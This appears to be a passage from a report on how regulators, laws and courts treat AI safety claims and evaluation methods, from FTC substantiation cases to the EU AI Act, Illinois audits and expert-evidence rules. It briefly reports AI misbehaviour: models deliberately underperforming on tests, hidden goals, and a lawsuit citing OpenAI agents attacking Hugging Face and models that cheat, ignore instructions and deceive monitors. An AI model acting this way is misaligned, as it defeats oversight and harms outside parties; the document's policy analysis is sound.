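Workado paid nothing under the settlement, but it had to email its subscribers about the case and report to the FTC each year for several years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although breaking an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Workado's advertisements ran until June 2024, and the order became final 14 months later. At that pace, a developer that replaces its models every few months could withdraw a model before the FTC finished with a claim about it.

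### A claim of zero bias

In its case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, the FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence to advertise its software as having zero gender or racial bias. It also alleged that IntelliVision falsely claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, and that it had too little evidence to claim that photographs couldn't fool the software.

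The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision requires competent and reliable testing before the company makes any claim of accuracy or lack of bias. The company must document the dates, methods and results of the tests, the number and source of the images and of the people in them, and any changes it made to the lighting or angles. Like Workado, it must keep anything that calls the results into question but need not publish the record.

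One gap is that if IntelliVision relies on a third party's tests and can't reasonably obtain all the documentation, it only has to keep what is available. Outside testing can be more independent than the company's own, but it doesn't guarantee that the test fits the product. Workado's figure also came from other people's tests.

A claim of "zero bias" resembles a developer's statement that it found no hidden goals. The FTC's approach would require the developer to have searched properly before making that statement. Deciding what counts as a proper search would be harder than for bias, because experts broadly agree on how to compare error rates between groups of faces but not on how to find hidden goals.

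### A hallucination rate in Texas

A settlement in Texas came closer to requiring disclosure of the method. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The Texas attorney general investigated whether the figure was misleading and announced the settlement in September 2024.

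By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent trials without a severe hallucination to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. If its checkers caught only half of the errors, it would have needed about 600,000. A hospital would also need to know whether a trial was a summary or a single sentence, and who decided which errors were severe.

When Pieces advertises such a measurement, the settlement requires it to explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it. Pieces can apparently use an independent audit instead, provided the advertised figures match the auditor's findings. The National Law Review summarises the terms somewhat differently, as a duty to disclose figures that an independent auditor's findings support. If the audit is an alternative, Pieces can keep its method private as long as somebody outside the company has checked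 the result.

Letting companies either publish their method or pay for an audit seems sensible, since an audit can protect trade secrets. But a hospital that sees only an audited figure still doesn't know what "severe" means, so it would be better to require companies to publish the definition in every case and let the audit replace disclosure of only the confidential details.

The Texas consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement with Pieces imposed none. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate, and the settlement binds only Pieces.

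### Publishing without misleading in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess whether a model has crossed them. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators.

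The law doesn't specify what a summary should contain. A developer could write that it had tested a model's knowledge of biology, that the model had stayed below the threshold and that no outsiders had taken part. Such a summary might well satisfy the law without giving the number of questions, the elicitation method or the grader's error rate.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is weaker than the FTC's doctrine when a claim is true but unsupported. Suppose a developer that has run no tests says, correctly, that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen. Under the FTC's doctrine, the lack of evidence would be enough to make an advertisement unlawful. Under SB 53, California would have to show that the statement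 was false or misleading, perhaps by arguing that it implied tests that never took place.

The prohibition is also narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The prohibition would not cover a false claim about jailbreaks that produce fraud advice or insults, although ordinary consumer law would still apply.

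Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version for five years. The full version gives investigators something to check, but nobody outside the company has to read the removed material. STREAM, by contrast, requires a statement from an independent party that has read it. A developer can also avoid these requirements by leaving the method out of its summary, since an omission from a summary isn't a redaction.

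The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If a false claim had a one in five chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000, a tiny amount for a company with revenue above $500 million. Damage to the developer's reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent. The law may make discovery more likely, because it protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and employees are often the only people who know how a test was done.

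The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records of their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with the governor, the state rewrote the act to resemble California's SB 53, which doesn't require replicable records, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The rewritten act, in force from January 1, 2027, appears to treat redactions much as California does.

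The replication duty would have required the developer to write down enough for someone else to repeat the test. This would have been valuable even though the records would have stayed private, because without the duty a developer might have no such record to produce when a regulator or reviewer later asks for it.

### What the European regulator can see

European Union law lets the regulator see much more of the method. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. The European Commission can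 request technical documentation, which must include the evaluation methods, criteria and measures as well as the results.

The details are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, or show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

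The Code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations, which it describes in terms of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and not a product of faulty methods, such as a marking scheme that rejects correct answers. It has external validity if it also holds outside the test. Workado's figure may have had internal validity if the students' academic test was sound, but it lacked external validity. Under the Code, elicitation should also match what a realistic attacker could do and guard against a model that deliberately performs badly.

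Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Much like a safety case, the report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 40% of the prompts in a refusal test were harmless, even five samples would include at least one of them 92% of the time.

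The public sees far less than the Commission. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Commission must also keep what it receives confidential. European readers therefore depend on the regulator, as readers of a confidential review depend on the reviewer.

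The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and obtain access to the model and its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California. It is too early to know how often the Commission will use these powers.

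Under the AI Act, a developer can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, but the Act has no equivalent penalty for exaggerating in a launch announcement. But the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. This resembles the FTC's doctrine, and a developer that advertises to European consumers could be subject to both.

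### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has added an annual independent audit to California's approach. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, as the third state law of its kind and the first to require such an audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds that the act otherwise closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, with stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting.

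Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification, which is partly right. The audit mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. If the framework commits the developer to a private jailbreak test before each release, an auditor can find out whether the developer ran the test and reported the result accurately. But a developer could pass the audit with a poor test if that was the test its framework described.

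How well an audit supports a safety claim depends largely on what the auditor can see. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as setting rules on auditors' access, on reporting, on record-keeping and on publishing the results. An audit based only on policies and final reports would barely reach the lowest AI Assurance Level.

The developer hires the auditor, as in financial audits. But financial auditing has detailed standards and regulators that inspect the auditors. AI auditing is much less mature, so early audits may vary widely in quality.

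The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) also describes the law as taking effect in two stages. The law covers developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The delay gives auditors time to prepare, but the law will not require developers to produce an audited account of their safety practices for models they release in 2026.

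### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for outside auditors, but companies accepted it voluntarily. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies also agreed to internal controls and a board committee to oversee safety.

The Accord applied to all six companies at once, more than a year before the first Illinois audits. It has already had some effect, since OpenAI linked its agreements with embedded evaluators to its commitments under the Accord. But the Accord isn't legally enforceable. A company that gave its auditor little access or ignored the findings would face criticism and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the Accord. However, if a company publicly promised an external audit and never held one, the FTC could treat the promise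 as deceptive.

### California's case against OpenAI

Ordinary consumer law may matter as much as the new AI laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

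California's lawsuit against OpenAI is mainly about the company's conduct, but it also challenges the company's safety statements. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. It also reports a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which alleges, among other things, that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also reports that the complaint alleges misleading statements to consumers and the public.

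According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta contrasts OpenAI's safety promises with models that cheat, ignore instructions and try to deceive their monitors. He also argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the full extent of the violations unknown. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

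OpenAI's disclosures of damaging facts about its models could help either side. They make a charge of concealment harder to sustain, but they also give the state evidence that a more secretive company would have withheld. If courts punish developers for what they disclose while those that disclose nothing escape, developers will disclose less. Rules that require disclosure from everyone, such as SB 53, reduce this problem.

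The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A company that repeats a misleading safety claim to many customers could therefore pay more under the older law than under SB 53.

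### Experts who do not show their method

If a safety claim reaches an American court, somebody will have to defend the method behind it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert testimony from the jury. The Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. A judge can't answer most of these questions about a method that nobody has disclosed.

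When the case returned to a lower appeals court in 1995, the families' experts still hadn't properly explained how they reached their conclusions. The judges noted that they had only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances that their methods were reliable, and ruled that this was not enough. A developer provides much the same when it says that its expert team tested a model thoroughly and found it safe.

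*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerns a different weakness, a gap between disclosed data and the conclusion drawn from it. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed it partly on his exposure to chemicals called PCBs at work. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, holding that a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". The experts lacked a sound argument that the mouse results applied to Joiner, just as a developer with a fully documented benchmark may lack a sound argument that its results apply to real use.

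Courts don't require scientists to publish their methods. Under *Daubert*, publication is relevant but not essential, since some good research is too new or too specialised to have been published. In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must normally give the other side a report containing the reasons and data behind each opinion. A judge can order the other side to keep trade secrets confidential. The other side has strong reason to look for mistakes, so its review is more demanding than one by someone the developer has chosen.

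These rules govern testimony, so they don't stop a developer from making unsupported claims on its website. They apply only if somebody sues and the case gets as far as expert testimony. Many cases settle before then, leaving the public with neither the method nor a ruling. California's state courts, where the attorney general has sued OpenAI, don't follow *Daubert*, but the state's supreme court adopted a similar approach in 2012, drawing on *Joiner*.

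### Access, checking and penalties

Of the approaches below, only the Texas settlement can require a company to explain its method to the public.

| Approach | Who sees the method | Who checks it | What a false claim costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation | The company, and the FTC if it asks | The FTC, if it investigates | Usually an order without a fine the first time; more than $50,000 for each breach of the order |
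| Texas settlement with Pieces | Customers and the public, or apparently an independent auditor instead | Informed readers or the auditor | Nothing under the settlement; up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer law |
| California SB 53 | The developer; the public gets a summary | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can investigate | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | State authorities, if they investigate | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
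| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission; the public gets a summary at most | The Commission or experts it appoints | For misleading the Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, within the law's access rules | The auditor, every year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
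| White House Accord | An external auditor, as far as the company allows | The auditor | No legal penalty under the Accord |
| Expert evidence in federal court | The judge and the other side, in confidence if necessary | The other side's experts | The judge may exclude the testimony, which can lose the case |
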